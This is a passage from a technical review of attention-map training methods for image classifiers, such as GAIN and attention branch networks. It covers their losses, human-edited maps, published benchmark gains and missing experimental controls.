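The ratio at the gate also doesn't determine how much each region affects the classification, because training determines how the perception branch uses the values it receives. A later layer that subtracts 2 and sets negative results to zero would turn 3.8 and 2.2 into 1.8 and 0.2, restoring the contrast of the plain gate. A layer with large weights could also amplify the 0.2 that the plain gate lets through.

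Iida, Komatsu and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Explanation Generation Based on Lambda Attention Branch Networks*, built a stricter gate for retinal photographs and magnetic images of the sun. They set every map value below a threshold to zero before applying the plain gate, so the perception branch receives nothing from those cells. The threshold was 0.75 for the retinal photographs and 0.5 for the solar images. In the boat example, either threshold would reduce the water's map value from 0.2 to 0.

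Even this blocks cells rather than pixels. In the retina version, seven blocks of layers come before the gate, each containing a "lambda" layer that relates positions across the whole picture, so information from a dark cell may already have reached a bright one. Iida and colleagues also added a loss that replaces the parts of the picture where the map is dark with an average training image and penalizes any change in the prediction. GAIN's mining loss instead erases the bright region and lowers the score that remains. Their loss needs a sensible average image, which Iida and colleagues note often doesn't exist for general photographs.

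### What trains the map

The training loss is the sum of two classification losses with equal weight:

$$L=L_{att}+L_{per}$$

The attention branch and the perception branch each have a cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the branch gives to the correct class. If the correct class is "boat" and the attention branch gives it a probability of 0.5 while the perception branch gives it 0.8, the total loss is $0.69+0.22=0.91$. Gradients from both branches reach the feature extractor.

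$L_{att}$ measures the error in the attention branch's own class prediction and does not use $M$, so despite its name, it is not an attention loss in the sense used for GAIN. Suppose the class map for "boat" has the value 4 on the boat and 2 on the water, and the other class maps are zero. With a weight of 1 and an offset of −3, the finished map is 0.73 on the boat and 0.27 on the water. With a weight of −1 and an offset of 3, the two values swap. The branch predicts the same class with the same confidence in both cases, because its prediction comes from the class maps before the final sum.

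$L_{att}$ makes the class maps informative, but training can favor one of the two finished maps over the other only through $L_{per}$. The map therefore takes whatever shape helps the perception branch classify the training pictures. If water helps, the map may be bright on water. GAIN has the same weakness when it is trained without marked regions.

Later researchers found that labels alone only loosely determine the map. *LFI CAM* (2021) reports that the map is unstable and poor with some hyperparameter settings. In *Attention Lattice Adapter* (2025), Hirano, Wada and colleagues found that maps in this family of networks can shrink to a few pixels. They suspect the attention branch acts as a bypass, so the model learns to use only a small part of the features.

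Hirano and colleagues set every value in the attention map to one in every second epoch and leave the attention branch unchanged during that epoch. They use the plain gate, so a map of ones passes every feature at full strength, and the perception branch receives the full background for half its training. This should discourage tiny maps, but it also regularly trains the perception branch to classify using whatever lies outside the bright region.

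### One map for each task

A single map is awkward when a network has to make several predictions about one picture. Fukui and colleagues trained a version on photographs of faces with 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the person is wearing earrings. Its attention branch produces one map per attribute. Averaging a map and applying a sigmoid gives the attention branch's prediction for that attribute. The same map also weights the features for the perception branch, which runs once per attribute. From each run, the network keeps only the prediction for the attribute whose map was used.

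This version omits the final sum over class maps, so the attention branch's own loss trains each map directly. Each map also corresponds to a specific attribute, such as "earrings", unlike the single map. The perception branch must run 40 times per picture.

### Correcting the maps by hand

Mitsuhara and colleagues first confirmed on validation images that editing a map can change the network's prediction, then used edited maps as training data. They ran a trained attention branch network on the training images, collected the maps for the images it misclassified, corrected those maps, and trained the network further on them.

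The editing method depended on the dataset. For ImageNet, the researchers enlarged each 14 by 14 map to 224 by 224 pixels, laid it over the photograph, and let users add or remove brightness by dragging a mouse. They then shrank the edited map back to 14 by 14. 43 users edited 30,917 maps, about 720 each, from the 100 categories on which the network did worst.

For photographs of birds, several people had already marked each picture with circles, called bubbles, around the parts they used to tell two species apart. Mitsuhara and colleagues combined these marks into a map using kernel density estimation, which spreads each mark out smoothly and adds up the overlaps, so the map is brightest where the most people had marked. The third dataset consisted of retinal photographs, 81 with signs of disease and 120 without. Its corrected maps were the masks that specialists had drawn around the lesions.

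These three targets mean different things. A lesion mask shows where the disease is, and a density of bubbles shows what people needed to see to identify a bird. An edited ImageNet map partly reflects which edits corrected the network's prediction, because the editing tool displayed the network's top three predictions while the user dragged the mouse. A user who stopped when the right answer appeared may not have marked the same region as they would have without that display.

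The choice of pictures matters even more. Collecting only misclassified pictures directs the users' effort to where the network fails, but it misses pictures that the network classifies correctly from a background cue, such as a boat recognized by the water around it. The bird experiment was less affected by this problem, since every training picture had bubbles and the researchers started with those on which the network was least confident.

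### The map-matching loss

Further training uses the original loss plus the distance between the two maps:

$$L=L_{att}+L_{per}+\gamma\,\lVert M'-M\rVert_2$$

$M$ is the network's map, $M'$ is the corrected map, and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared differences. The factor $\gamma$ scales the last term, which Mitsuhara and colleagues found was usually larger than the other two.

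With the invented boat map from GAIN (0.9 on the cabin, 0.6 on the hull, 0.2 on the mast and 0.1 on the water) and a corrected map of 1, 1, 1 and 0, the squared differences add up to 0.82, and the distance is the square root of that, 0.91. GAIN's external supervision loss uses the squared differences without the root. If every error shrinks to a tenth of its size, the gradient of GAIN's loss on each cell also shrinks to a tenth. The gradient of the map-matching loss stays the same, because the slope of a distance does not depend on how far away the target is. The map-matching loss therefore keeps correcting small mismatches that GAIN's loss has little effect on.

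This stage updates only the two branches and leaves the feature extractor unchanged. The map-matching loss depends only on the map, which the attention branch produces, so the gradient of this loss never reaches the perception branch. The perception branch learns only from its own classification loss, using features multiplied by a different map.

Suppose the old map was 0.9 on the water and the corrected map is 0. The default gate used to turn a feature value of 2 into 3.8, and now leaves it at 2. The water features are no longer amplified, but they still reach the perception branch, and the loss doesn't penalize the branch for using them if they help classify boats.

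Keeping the extractor fixed also limits what the network can learn from the corrections. If none of the extractor's channels distinguishes a hull from a wave, editing the map cannot create one that does. A cell on the hull may also carry information about the water beside it, so brightening or dimming the cell affects both. But the extractor has learned from 1.2 million pictures, and training it further on a much smaller set of edited ones could damage features that the other categories need. Mitsuhara and colleagues report better accuracy on all three datasets after training with the extractor fixed, though the perception branch could still be using the background.

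### GAIN and the attention branch network compared

| | GAIN | Attention branch network |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the map | Gradients of a class score | A trained branch of the network |
| Maps per picture | One for each true class | One, or one per task |
| What shapes the map without people | The score left after erasing the bright region | The accuracy of the perception branch |
| What people supply | Masks or boxes for some training pictures | Corrected maps |
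| When they supply it | Before training | After a first round of training |
| What remains at test time | The original classifier | The classifier, the branch and the gate |

People who draw masks for extended GAIN mark the object without seeing what the network did, so the masks can be reused for any other model. Editing an attention branch network's maps instead means correcting one network's mistakes. This can save effort because maps that are already good need no work, but a new network makes different mistakes and so needs new edits.

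With a trained attention branch network, unlike a guided attention inference network, an engineer can redraw the map for a single picture, run the perception branch again and see whether the answer changes. *Learning from AI* (2023) uses this editing for teaching. An expert first edits maps to build knowledge into the network, and then a human learner edits maps and sees how the network's answers change.

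To avoid the labour of editing maps, Iwayoshi, Mitsuhara and colleagues (2021) added GAIN's mining loss to a trained attention branch network in *Attention Mining Branch for Optimizing Attention Map*. The network already produces its map in the forward pass, so the method needs no gradients to compute it. The method erases the map's bright region from the feature maps instead of the image. A copy of the perception branch with the same weights then classifies what is left, and the loss is the probability it still gives to the correct class.

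Erasing features takes less computation than erasing pixels because the extractor doesn't have to run again. It is also less thorough, because the cells next to the boat's erased cells may still contain traces of the boat, whereas no later layer can recover the pixels that GAIN erases. The mask is also very steep, with a steepness of 100 compared with 10 in the boat example, so the loss can adjust only the parts of the map already near the threshold.

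Iwayoshi and colleagues expected this loss to make the map cover only the object, although it separates the object from its background no better here than in GAIN. In the follow-up *Complement Objective Mining Branch for Optimizing Attention Map*, Iwayoshi, Adachi and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that unnecessary bright regions remain, and they try a loss that evens out the probabilities of the wrong classes. Used without the mining loss, it raised accuracy on the bird photographs to 43.98 percent, compared with 37.42 percent for the maps built from bubbles. This method never compared the map with anything a person had marked, so better accuracy on this dataset didn't require human guidance about where to look.

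### Video, driving and games

Editing maps by hand is impractical for video because each clip has many frames. In *Object-ABN*, Nitta, Hirakawa and colleagues (2022) replaced the human editors with a segmentation model that outlines people and objects in each frame, and trained the maps to match the outlines. The maps became much sharper with almost no change in accuracy. The method assumes that people and objects identify an action. But backgrounds are also known to help in recognizing actions, so in another version Nitta and colleagues gave the network three maps, one for objects, one for the background and one without any target.

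*ST-ABN* (Mitsuhara, Hirakawa and colleagues, 2021) gives each video frame its own spatial map and a single weight for its importance. The spatial maps use the gate $1+M$ and the frame weights use the plain gate, but the network applies them to separate copies of the features and then merges the copies. A frame with a weight of zero disappears from one copy but remains in the other at full strength or more, so it can still affect the answer, as a dark region can in the original design.

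In *Visual Explanation by Attention Branch Network for End-to-end Learning-based Self-driving* (2019), the network controls a simulated car's steering and throttle using the camera image and the car's current speed. The map covers only the image, so it can't show how much the speed influenced a decision to brake.

In *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues (2021) trained networks to play Atari games. Their network has two outputs, the probabilities of the possible moves and an estimate of the future score, each with its own map and plain gate. The games have no class labels, so the maps are learned entirely from the rewards. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, the map for the moves was bright on the oxygen gauge just before the submarine surfaced for air, but not once the gauge was full.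 This is consistent with the network surfacing because the gauge was low, though the example was chosen to illustrate the method.

### Transformer versions

Hirano and colleagues built their network on CLIP's image encoder. In earlier attention branch networks, an engineer had to choose where to split the classifier. Hirano and colleagues' attention branch instead takes features from several layers and learns how to combine them. As in the earlier networks, the attention map multiplies the features, and the loss adds the two branches' classification errors.

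*TAB* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter design in a model that describes the differences between two photographs. All visual information has to pass through one attention layer with a single set of weights over the image patches. Transformer layers usually have a skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, much as the 1 in the gate $1+M$ does. TAB removes this connection from its attention layer, so setting all the patch weights to zero stops visual information from reaching the language model, which then answers that nothing has changed.

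Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues train these weights on boxes that people drew around the changes, and users can edit the weights afterwards, as with an attention branch network. However, the patches pass through eleven transformer layers before the bottleneck, so a weight of zero blocks a patch's token but not the information from it that other tokens already contain.

Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, trained a vision transformer's attention to match records of where people look in photographs. The training changed only the parameters of the self-attention layers. The model's attention maps moved closer to the human ones, and by more than those of a control model trained on the same records assigned to the wrong pictures. Accuracy on ImageNet stayed the same.

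An equivalent procedure on a ResNet-50, using Grad-CAM, cut accuracy from 80.3 to 68.7 percent. Knights suggests that transformers suit this training better because their attention is separate from their stored features. However, the correlation between the ResNet's maps and the human ones also fell, from 0.39 to 0.11. The training failed to achieve its objective, so the result is weak evidence about what happens to a convolutional network whose maps do come to match human ones.

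## Published gains in segmentation and classification

In 2018 and 2019, the papers that introduced GAIN and the attention branch network reported higher benchmark scores than ordinary training achieved. Later methods have surpassed those scores. The gains show that the new training helped, but they may not come from better attention maps. A new design often also adds layers, a loss term, training time or labels, and only a control experiment can separate their effects from the map's.

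### GAIN's maps as seeds for segmentation

GAIN only classifies pictures, so to test it on semantic segmentation, Li and colleagues used its attention maps as training data for a second network. For each class in a picture's label, they kept the pixels whose map value was above 20 percent of the map's maximum. These pixels, called seeds, marked where the second network should predict that class. The background pixels came from a separate saliency network, which picks out whatever stands out in a picture.

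The second network was SEC ("seed, expand and constrain"), an existing method that grows seeds into whole regions. It learned from the same PASCAL VOC 2012 images as GAIN, covering 20 object classes plus background. A final step, the conditional random field (CRF), shifts the predicted outlines towards colour edges. The table gives the mIoU in percent on 1,449 validation and 1,456 test images. AE-PSL is one of the earlier methods that erase in several rounds.

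| Method | Extra labels for the maps | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | None | 50.7 | 51.7 |
| AE-PSL | None | 55.0 | 55.7 |
| GAIN with SEC | None | 55.3 | 56.8 |
| Extended GAIN with SEC | 200 boxes | 56.8 | 57.6 |
| Extended GAIN with SEC | 1,464 boxes | 58.0 | 59.2 |
| Extended GAIN with SEC | 200 masks | 58.3 | 59.6 |
| Extended GAIN with SEC | 1,464 masks | 60.5 | 62.1 |

GAIN's maps raised SEC's score by 4.6 points on validation and 5.1 on test. In the journal version, Li and colleagues give the validation scores for each class. The score rose from 27.6 to 49.1 for boats, from 45.4 to 63.6 for trains, from 52.5 to 68.1 for people and from 38.1 to 51.4 for bottles. These four classes account for about 70 percent of the total gain. Scores fell for five classes, including tables, which dropped from 28.3 to 20.0.

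The result for boats is puzzling. Li and colleagues report that GAIN without marked regions captures the water along with the boat, and seeds in the water should reduce the overlap with the boat. The saliency network may explain this if it marked the water as background regardless of GAIN's map. Li and colleagues did not run SEC on ordinary Grad-CAM maps with the same background pixels, so their results cannot separate the effect of the attention mining loss from that of the saliency network. Saliency networks also usually learn from hand-drawn masks of foreground objects. If this one did, the training relied on human input beyond class labels, although Li and colleagues list the result under image-level labels alone.

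GAIN improved on SEC even without the CRF, scoring 50.8 on validation against SEC's 44.8. That 6.0-point gap was wider than the 4.6-point gap with the CRF. But adding the CRF to SEC alone raised its score by 5.9 points, more than GAIN's maps added when both systems used the CRF.

GAIN's lead over AE-PSL was only 0.3 points on validation and 1.1 on test. On validation, GAIN led because it scored much higher for people. AE-PSL was ahead in 12 of the 21 classes, and by an average of 0.5 points over the 20 classes other than people. Li and colleagues report no repeated runs, so retraining could easily reverse the 0.3-point lead. GAIN has a clearer practical advantage because it needs only one network and no repeated erasing.

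Masks helped more than boxes, though with diminishing returns. The first 200 masks added 3.0 points on validation, and the next 1,264 added another 2.2. Using 1,464 boxes gave a slightly lower score than using 200 masks, but boxes take one fifteenth as long to draw per picture, so 1,464 of them take only about as long as 98 masks. Li and colleagues used these labels only to train the maps, not SEC, which isolates the labels' effect on the maps. But anyone with 1,464 masks could also train the segmentation network on them directly, and the papers do not report how well that would have worked.

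Changing the segmentation network raised the score almost as much as changing the maps. For the journal version, Li and colleagues replaced SEC with a network built on a ResNet-101 and fed it GAIN's maps in the same way. The validation score rose from 55.3 to 59.4, and it reached 64.1 with maps trained on 1,464 masks.

### The same benchmark in 2026

Methods that learn from image labels alone now score far higher than GAIN did even with masks. In the comparison in *CRF Loss is How Networks Should Learn Boundaries in Weakly Supervised Segmentation* (Li and Boykov, 2026), the best of them scores 75.5 on validation and 75.9 on test, while the paper's own method scores 81.1 and 81.0. That method relies on two large pretrained models: DINOv3, with an added part that matches image regions to words, and SAM, which outlines objects without naming them. It also processes enlarged and flipped copies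 of the images at test time. Without these copies, it scores 77.8 on validation.

*Weakly Supervised Segmentation as Semantic-Based Regularization* (2026) lists validation scores of about 71 to 77 for methods that learn from image labels, similar to those for methods that learn from boxes or scribbles. The highest-scoring image-label method, by Sun and colleagues, reaches 77.2. Li and Boykov list a method by Sun and colleagues with the same score among those that use SAM, so methods listed under "image labels" can also rely heavily on outside models.

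The 20-point rise in scores since GAIN can't be credited to better attention maps alone, because the networks that turn maps into segmentations have also changed. Li and Boykov measured the effect of this second stage by keeping the maps fixed and changing only how the segmentation network learned from them. When they gave each pixel the class with the highest map value and trained with ordinary cross-entropy, the network scored 40.2 mIoU on validation. When they kept the uncertainty in the maps, rescaled the values and used a loss that gives uncertain pixels less weight, it scored 77.8. Two sets of maps can therefore be compared by mIoU only if everything after the maps is the same in both runs.

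### A controlled comparison of map-widening methods

Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, ran controlled comparisons of this kind for a related task, locating the single object in a picture after training on class labels. They did not test GAIN or segmentation. They compared CAM with five later methods, most of which hide or erase parts of the picture or its features, much as GAIN does. Every method got the same training time, 30 random choices of settings, and the same small set of pictures with boxes or masks for picking the best settings. The comparison covered three networks and three datasets and took about 9,000 GPU hours.

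CAM averaged 63.8 percent. The best later method scored 0.2 points higher, and the worst scored 1.1 points lower. ACoL, probably the method closest to GAIN's mining loss, averaged 0.9 points less than CAM. It erases the brightest region from a feature map and trains a second classifier on what remains. Choe and colleagues had used each network's best checkpoint from training, but later decided that these early peaks were mostly noise. The extended version, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), used the final checkpoints instead, and no later method then beat CAM on average.

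Choe and colleagues trace part of the large improvements reported in earlier papers to the threshold that turns a map into a region. For example, a map might have values of 0.9 on a boat's cabin, 0.15 on the hull, 0.12 on the mast and 0.05 on the water. A threshold at 20 percent of the maximum (0.18) keeps only the cabin, while one at 10 percent keeps the whole boat and excludes the water. A method that makes maps flatter will therefore look better at a fixed threshold even if it ranks the pixels no better than before. Choe and colleagues removed this effect by scoring every method at its own best threshold or across all thresholds.

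Li and colleagues followed SEC in using a fixed threshold of 20 percent. Some of GAIN's improvement may therefore have come from flatter maps. If so, a lower threshold on ordinary Grad-CAM maps would have achieved part of the improvement without new training.

Choe and colleagues also proved that class labels alone may not contain enough information to locate an object. Their example is a duck. Most photographs of ducks show water, but few show the feet, so a patch of water can be better evidence for the label than a patch with feet in it:

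$$p(\text{duck}\mid\text{water})>p(\text{duck}\mid\text{feet})$$

If water predicts the label "duck" better than a duck's feet do, a method that scores each patch by the true probability of the label given that patch will rank water above feet. Any threshold low enough to include the feet then also includes the water, so the method can draw the wrong region even when its scores are correct. To do better, it needs further information, such as pictures of water without ducks, or labelled regions that researchers use when choosing settings. Choe and colleagues found that the researchers behind several earlier papers had chosen settings by their scores on the test set. Readers cannot check whether this happened with GAIN's erasing mask, because its settings are unpublished.

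Choe and colleagues got better results by training a simple mask predictor on the same 5 to 10 labelled pictures per class that the other methods had used only for choosing settings. The predictor averaged 75.7 percent, nearly 12 points above CAM. This makes it more important to know how well the segmentation network would have done if Li and colleagues had trained it directly on the 1,464 masks.

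The comparison gave every method the same training time, which may penalize methods that need longer. On photographs of birds, a method called ADL correctly located 39.2 percent of the objects, against the published 52.4 percent, and *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* attributes the difference to shorter training. GAIN also differs from all the tested methods because it erases pixels through a smooth mask that the loss can adjust. The results are therefore a reason to test GAIN under the same rules, but they do not show that it would fail.

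Hide-and-Seek, which blanks out random patches of the training images, raised classification accuracy by 2.8 points on average in the extended version, but its localization score fell by 1.4. Hiding parts of the input during training can evidently improve a classifier without improving its attention map, so a gain in accuracy is weak evidence that the map is better.

### Accuracy with an attention branch

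The main published evidence for the attention branch network is its classification accuracy. Fukui and colleagues added the branch to ResNets of five depths and tested them on CIFAR-100, a set of very small pictures in 100 classes. The table gives the percentage of errors on 10,000 test pictures.

| Layers | Ordinary ResNet | With branch, gate $M$ | With branch, gate $1+M$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 31.47 | 30.61 | 30.46 |
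| 32 | 30.13 | 28.34 | 27.91 |
| 44 | 25.90 | 24.83 | 25.59 |
| 56 | 25.61 | 24.22 | 24.07 |
| 110 | 24.14 | 23.28 | 22.82 |

The attention branch lowered the error at every depth with either gate, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gain. The gain for any single network is less certain, because Fukui and colleagues give one figure per network and no spread over repeated runs. The ordinary network's error falls by 4.2 points between 32 and 44 layers but by only 0.3 between 44 and 56. Something besides depth must have affected these figures, perhaps a change of settings or variation between runs.

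A more serious problem is that the branch makes the network larger. These ResNets have three groups of layers, and the attention branch is modelled on the last. Each group has twice as many channels as the one before, and so about four times as many weights, which puts about three quarters of the weights in the last group. If the branch copies that group in full, the network grows by about three quarters. The 56-layer network with the branch has an error of 24.07 percent, almost the same as the 24.14 percent of an ordinary 110-layer network, so adding the branch helped about as much as adding ordinary layers.

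The attention branch also adds a second classification loss, which trains the feature extractor more directly than the loss from the perception branch does. This could improve the features even if the network never used the attention map. An experiment could test this by keeping the branch and its loss but passing the features on without multiplying them by the map. Fukui and colleagues compared the two gates with each other and with the ordinary network, but did not run this test.

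The attention branch network paper comes closest to isolating the map's effect in a plot of features from 5,000 car photographs. Before the gate, the features clustered by the direction the car faced, and after it they also separated by details of the car's shape. This suggests that the map changes what the perception branch receives, but the plot doesn't compare accuracy with and without the gate, so it cannot show how much of the gain is due to the map.

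On ImageNet, adding the attention branch to a ResNet-152 cut the error from 22.19 to 21.37 percent, or 410 fewer mistakes on 50,000 images. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gain on a test this large, but the extra layers and extra loss could. Fukui and colleagues also added the branch to SENet, and the error fell by 0.80 points, to 20.77 percent. SENet already weights its channels by importance, so the branch provides a benefit that channel weighting does not.

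Gains on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, varied widely between networks. Adding the attention branch to the 110-layer ResNet cut the error from 6.43 to 4.91 percent. Part of this gain may come from a difference in training, because Fukui and colleagues mark the baselines they retrained, and 6.43 is unmarked. They did retrain ResNeXt, a stronger network, and the branch cut its error from 3.84 to 3.80 percent, a difference of four images in 10,000.

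The largest published gain is on CompCars, a dataset of photographs showing 432 models of car. With a ResNet-101, accuracy rose from 90.2 to 97.1 percent, a gain of 6.9 points, although Fukui and colleagues give it as 6.2 in their text. The baseline looks weak, because an ordinary ResNet-101 named the car's manufacturer correctly in 90.1 percent of pictures, slightly less often than it named the exact model. Each model has only one manufacturer, so looking up the manufacturer of each predicted model would have given at least 90.2 percent. The baseline had probably not learned all it could, and better training might have closed part of the gap.

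### Accuracy after training on edited maps

Mitsuhara and colleagues reduced a network's error on the 100 hardest ImageNet classes from 31.16 to 30.88 percent by training it on 30,917 edited attention maps. ImageNet has 50 validation pictures per class, so the test covered 5,000 pictures, and the network classified only 14 more of them correctly.

In a smaller test with ten of these classes and 500 pictures, a ResNet-18 with an attention branch made 11 fewer mistakes after further training, a ResNet-50 made two fewer and a ResNet-34 made one fewer. Differences of one or two pictures are too small to interpret.

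The bird photographs come from the CUB-200-2010 dataset. Mitsuhara and colleagues label the figures in their results table as errors but treat them as accuracies in the text. They must be accuracies, because the top-5 figures are higher than the top-1 figures, and a network can't miss the right answer more often with five guesses than with one. The table below gives top-1 accuracy in percent for networks trained from scratch on the birds and for networks pretrained on ImageNet.

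| Network with attention branch | From scratch | From scratch, edited maps | Pretrained | Pretrained, edited maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 32.38 | 36.96 | 63.57 | 64.72 |
| ResNet-34 | 30.99 | 38.15 | 68.25 | 69.27 |
| ResNet-50 | 31.68 | 37.42 | 71.68 | 72.07 |

Human maps raised accuracy by 4.6 to 7.2 points when the network was trained only on the bird photographs. Pretraining alone raised accuracy by more than 30 points, and adding the maps after pretraining raised it by only another 0.4 to 1.2. The maps may supply information that a network short of data has not yet learned. Iwayoshi, Adachi and colleagues later achieved larger gains than any of these without human maps.

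Mitsuhara and colleagues split the 201 retinal photographs, taken from the IDRiD dataset, into five parts and tested on each part after training on the other four. With a ResNet-50, accuracy rose from 97.22 to 99.17 percent, or about four more photographs classified correctly. With a ResNet-34, it rose by 0.35 percentage points, which is less than one photograph (about 0.5 points).

The retinal masks also carry information about the diagnosis. A healthy eye has no lesions to mark, so if Mitsuhara and colleagues used an empty mask as its target, the target alone showed whether an eye was diseased. The map-matching loss would then teach the network the diagnosis a second time, along with the locations of the lesions. This is a legitimate use of lesion masks, but a network could benefit from them without any gating, for example by learning to outline lesions as a second task.

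All three experiments lack a control for the further training. Mitsuhara and colleagues compared each network before and after a new round of training that used edited maps. On ImageNet, this round also concentrated on images the network had misclassified, and further training on hard examples can raise accuracy by itself. Training a second copy of the network on the same images for the same number of steps, without the map-matching loss, would have isolated the effect of the edits. Mitsuhara and colleagues also scored the maps by their similarity to the human ones and by deleting and inserting bright regions, but those scores do not show what caused the gain in accuracy.

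### Medical applications

Medical researchers took up both designs because doctors want to see which part of an image led to a diagnosis. In *Interpretable deep learning approach for oral cancer classification*, Figueroa, Song and colleagues (2022) trained GAIN on pictures from a mobile mouth-screening device. They combined the classification and mining losses with boxes around the lesions, and report that the maps moved onto the correct areas. *Interpretable and Reliable Oral Cancer Classifier with Attention Mechanism* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), by several of the same researchers, uses the attention branch network and experts' knowledge of where to look.

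Kashyap and colleagues trained a network to identify which lung is cloudy in a chest X-ray, using 57,430 images for training and 8,074 for testing. They measured AUROC, the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random image with the finding than to a random image without it. Guessing would score 0.5. GAIN raised the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.77 for the right lung and from 0.74 to 0.78 for the left.

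Here too, extra training is a possible cause. Kashyap and colleagues trained the baseline for 20 epochs, then started GAIN from that trained baseline and continued for another 50 epochs at a lower learning rate. They did not report results from training the baseline for the same additional 50 epochs with the classification loss alone.

The task also makes a well-placed map easy to learn. The box for a cloudy area in the left lung is always in the left lung, so the label already determines which half of the image should be bright. The network could learn to brighten that half whenever it predicts "left", and its map would look sensible on every correctly classified image. Kashyap and colleagues described GAIN's benefit as limited and mostly confined to localization, and they questioned how closely, if at all, a map's localization is related to accuracy.

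## Tests that edit the map or score it

Changing only an attention branch network's map can isolate the map's effect, which comparing accuracy before and after training cannot do. Mitsuhara and colleagues changed only the maps for 1,000 images before they trained on any edited maps.

### Editing 1,000 maps

Researchers took a trained ResNet-152 with an attention branch and 1,000 ImageNet validation pictures that it had misclassified. They redrew the attention maps by hand and ran the perception branch again without changing the network's weights. The network then classified 168 of the pictures correctly, so the top-1 error fell from 100 to 83.2 percent. The top-5 error, which counts a picture as wrong only if the correct label is missing from the network's five best guesses, fell from 19.0 to 15.8 percent.

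One picture showed a Dalmatian and a soccer ball. The original attention map was bright on the ball, and the network classified the picture as "soccer ball". After an editor moved the brightness to the dog, the classification changed to "Dalmatian". The picture and the weights stayed the same, so the edit to the map must have caused the change.

The 16.8 percent is harder to interpret because the editors knew the right answer. The picture contained both the Dalmatian and the ball, and "Dalmatian" was right only because it was ImageNet's label, so an editor who brightened the attention map over the dog was in effect telling the network the label.

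Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, measured how much knowing the correct label can help. They made 324 versions of each ImageNet picture, at different zooms and positions, and counted the picture as correct if a classifier got any of them right. An ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 75.75 to 96.78 percent. Guessing 324 different labels out of 1,000 would score 32.4 percent, so luck explains only part of the result. Someone who knows the label and can keep trying will usually find a view of the picture that the classifier labels correctly, with or without an attention map. Mitsuhara and colleagues do not report how many attempts their editors made.

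The top-1 error also could not rise, because the network had misclassified every chosen picture before the edits. In 810 of the 1,000 pictures, the correct label was among the network's second to fifth guesses. If an edit only removed the top guess, and each of the next four was equally likely to replace it, about 20 percent of the pictures would be classified correctly, which is more than the careful edits achieved. Random edits would not always remove the top guess, so their success rate would be lower, but the experiment does not show how much lower.

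The top-5 error is a fairer measure because it could have gone up. It improved by a net 32 pictures.

### Editing without knowing the answer

A proper control would make edits of the same size in random places and include pictures the network had classified correctly. If random edits fixed 3 percent of the wrong answers and careful edits fixed 16.8 percent, the position of the edit would clearly matter. The correctly classified pictures would show how many right answers the edits turn wrong. Mitsuhara and colleagues report neither control, and no one appears to have published them for an attention branch network since.

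Random edits would also show whether an edited map affects the network just because it is unusual. In *Learning from AI*, for example, the learner's edited maps contain only zeros and ones, while the network's own maps can take any value in between.

The closest experiment used a different classifier. In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always improve…*, Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) studied a system that identifies birds by comparing patches of a photograph with patches of similar training photographs. Users who did not know the bird's species could choose which patches the system compared, and then had to accept or reject its original answer. The system had been right on 300 of the photographs and wrong on the other 300.

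Eighteen participants, mostly graduate students in machine learning, made 1,400 decisions. Those who could redirect the system judged its answers correctly 73.57 percent of the time, versus 72.68 percent for those who saw a fixed explanation, a difference well within chance (p = 0.749). When an edit turned a right answer into a wrong one, users accepted the original, correct answer 75 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent when the answer stayed right. The study measured people's judgments and included no random edits, so it doesn't supply the missing control, but it shows that the benefit of editing can vanish when the editor doesn't know the label and half the answers are already right.

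An edit can also follow a fixed rule that needs no label. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (2019) tested a game-playing network that reads the screen through attention weights, setting every weight below a tenth of the maximum to zero and rescaling the rest. The network played four Atari games as well as before, which is good evidence that it did not need what the attention layer passed on from low-weight areas. The same edit would reveal less in an attention branch network with the default gate $1+M$, which still passes a region's features when $M$ is zero.

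### Deletion and insertion scores

Another approach keeps the map as it is and edits the picture. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced two scores for this purpose. The deletion score starts with the whole picture and removes pixels in the order of their map values, brightest first, while recording the probability of the predicted class. If the map is right about what matters, the probability drops quickly. With $p_t$ as the probability after $t$ of $N$ steps, the score is the area under the curve:

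$$D=\sum_{t=1}^{N}\frac{p_{t-1}+p_t}{2N}$$

A lower deletion score is better. The insertion score starts with a heavily blurred picture and restores the pixels in the same order, so a larger area under the curve is better.

In the invented boat example, suppose a map ranks the cabin first, then the hull, the mast and the water. If the network relies on the boat, the probability might fall from 0.9 to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, for a deletion score of 0.29. If it relies on the water, the probability might fall from 0.9 to 0.85, 0.8, 0.75 and 0, for a score of 0.71. Both networks have the same map, and therefore the same overlap with the boat, but the deletion score distinguishes them.

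Mitsuhara and colleagues computed both scores on the bird photographs (CUB) and the retinal photographs (IDRiD). "ABN" is the attention branch network before training on human maps, and "edited" is the same network afterwards.

| Data and network | Deletion, Grad-CAM | Deletion, ABN | Deletion, edited | Insertion, Grad-CAM | Insertion, ABN | Insertion, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, ResNet-18 | 0.072 | 0.156 | 0.104 | 0.373 | 0.363 | 0.500 |
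| CUB, ResNet-34 | 0.133 | 0.092 | 0.078 | 0.478 | 0.573 | 0.584 |
| CUB, ResNet-50 | 0.148 | 0.071 | 0.056 | 0.397 | 0.633 | 0.683 |
| IDRiD, ResNet-18 | 0.306 | 0.420 | 0.273 | 0.620 | 0.603 | 0.870 |
| IDRiD, ResNet-34 | 0.296 | 0.390 | 0.298 | 0.709 | 0.688 | 0.883 |
| IDRiD, ResNet-50 | 0.285 | 0.384 | 0.310 | 0.747 | 0.652 | 0.892 |

Training on human-edited maps improved the insertion and deletion scores of all six networks. Compared with Grad-CAM, the networks trained this way always did better on insertion but did worse on deletion in three of the six cases, one of them by a very small margin. Mitsuhara and colleagues conclude that their method beats conventional ones on both scores, but the deletion results are too mixed to support that.

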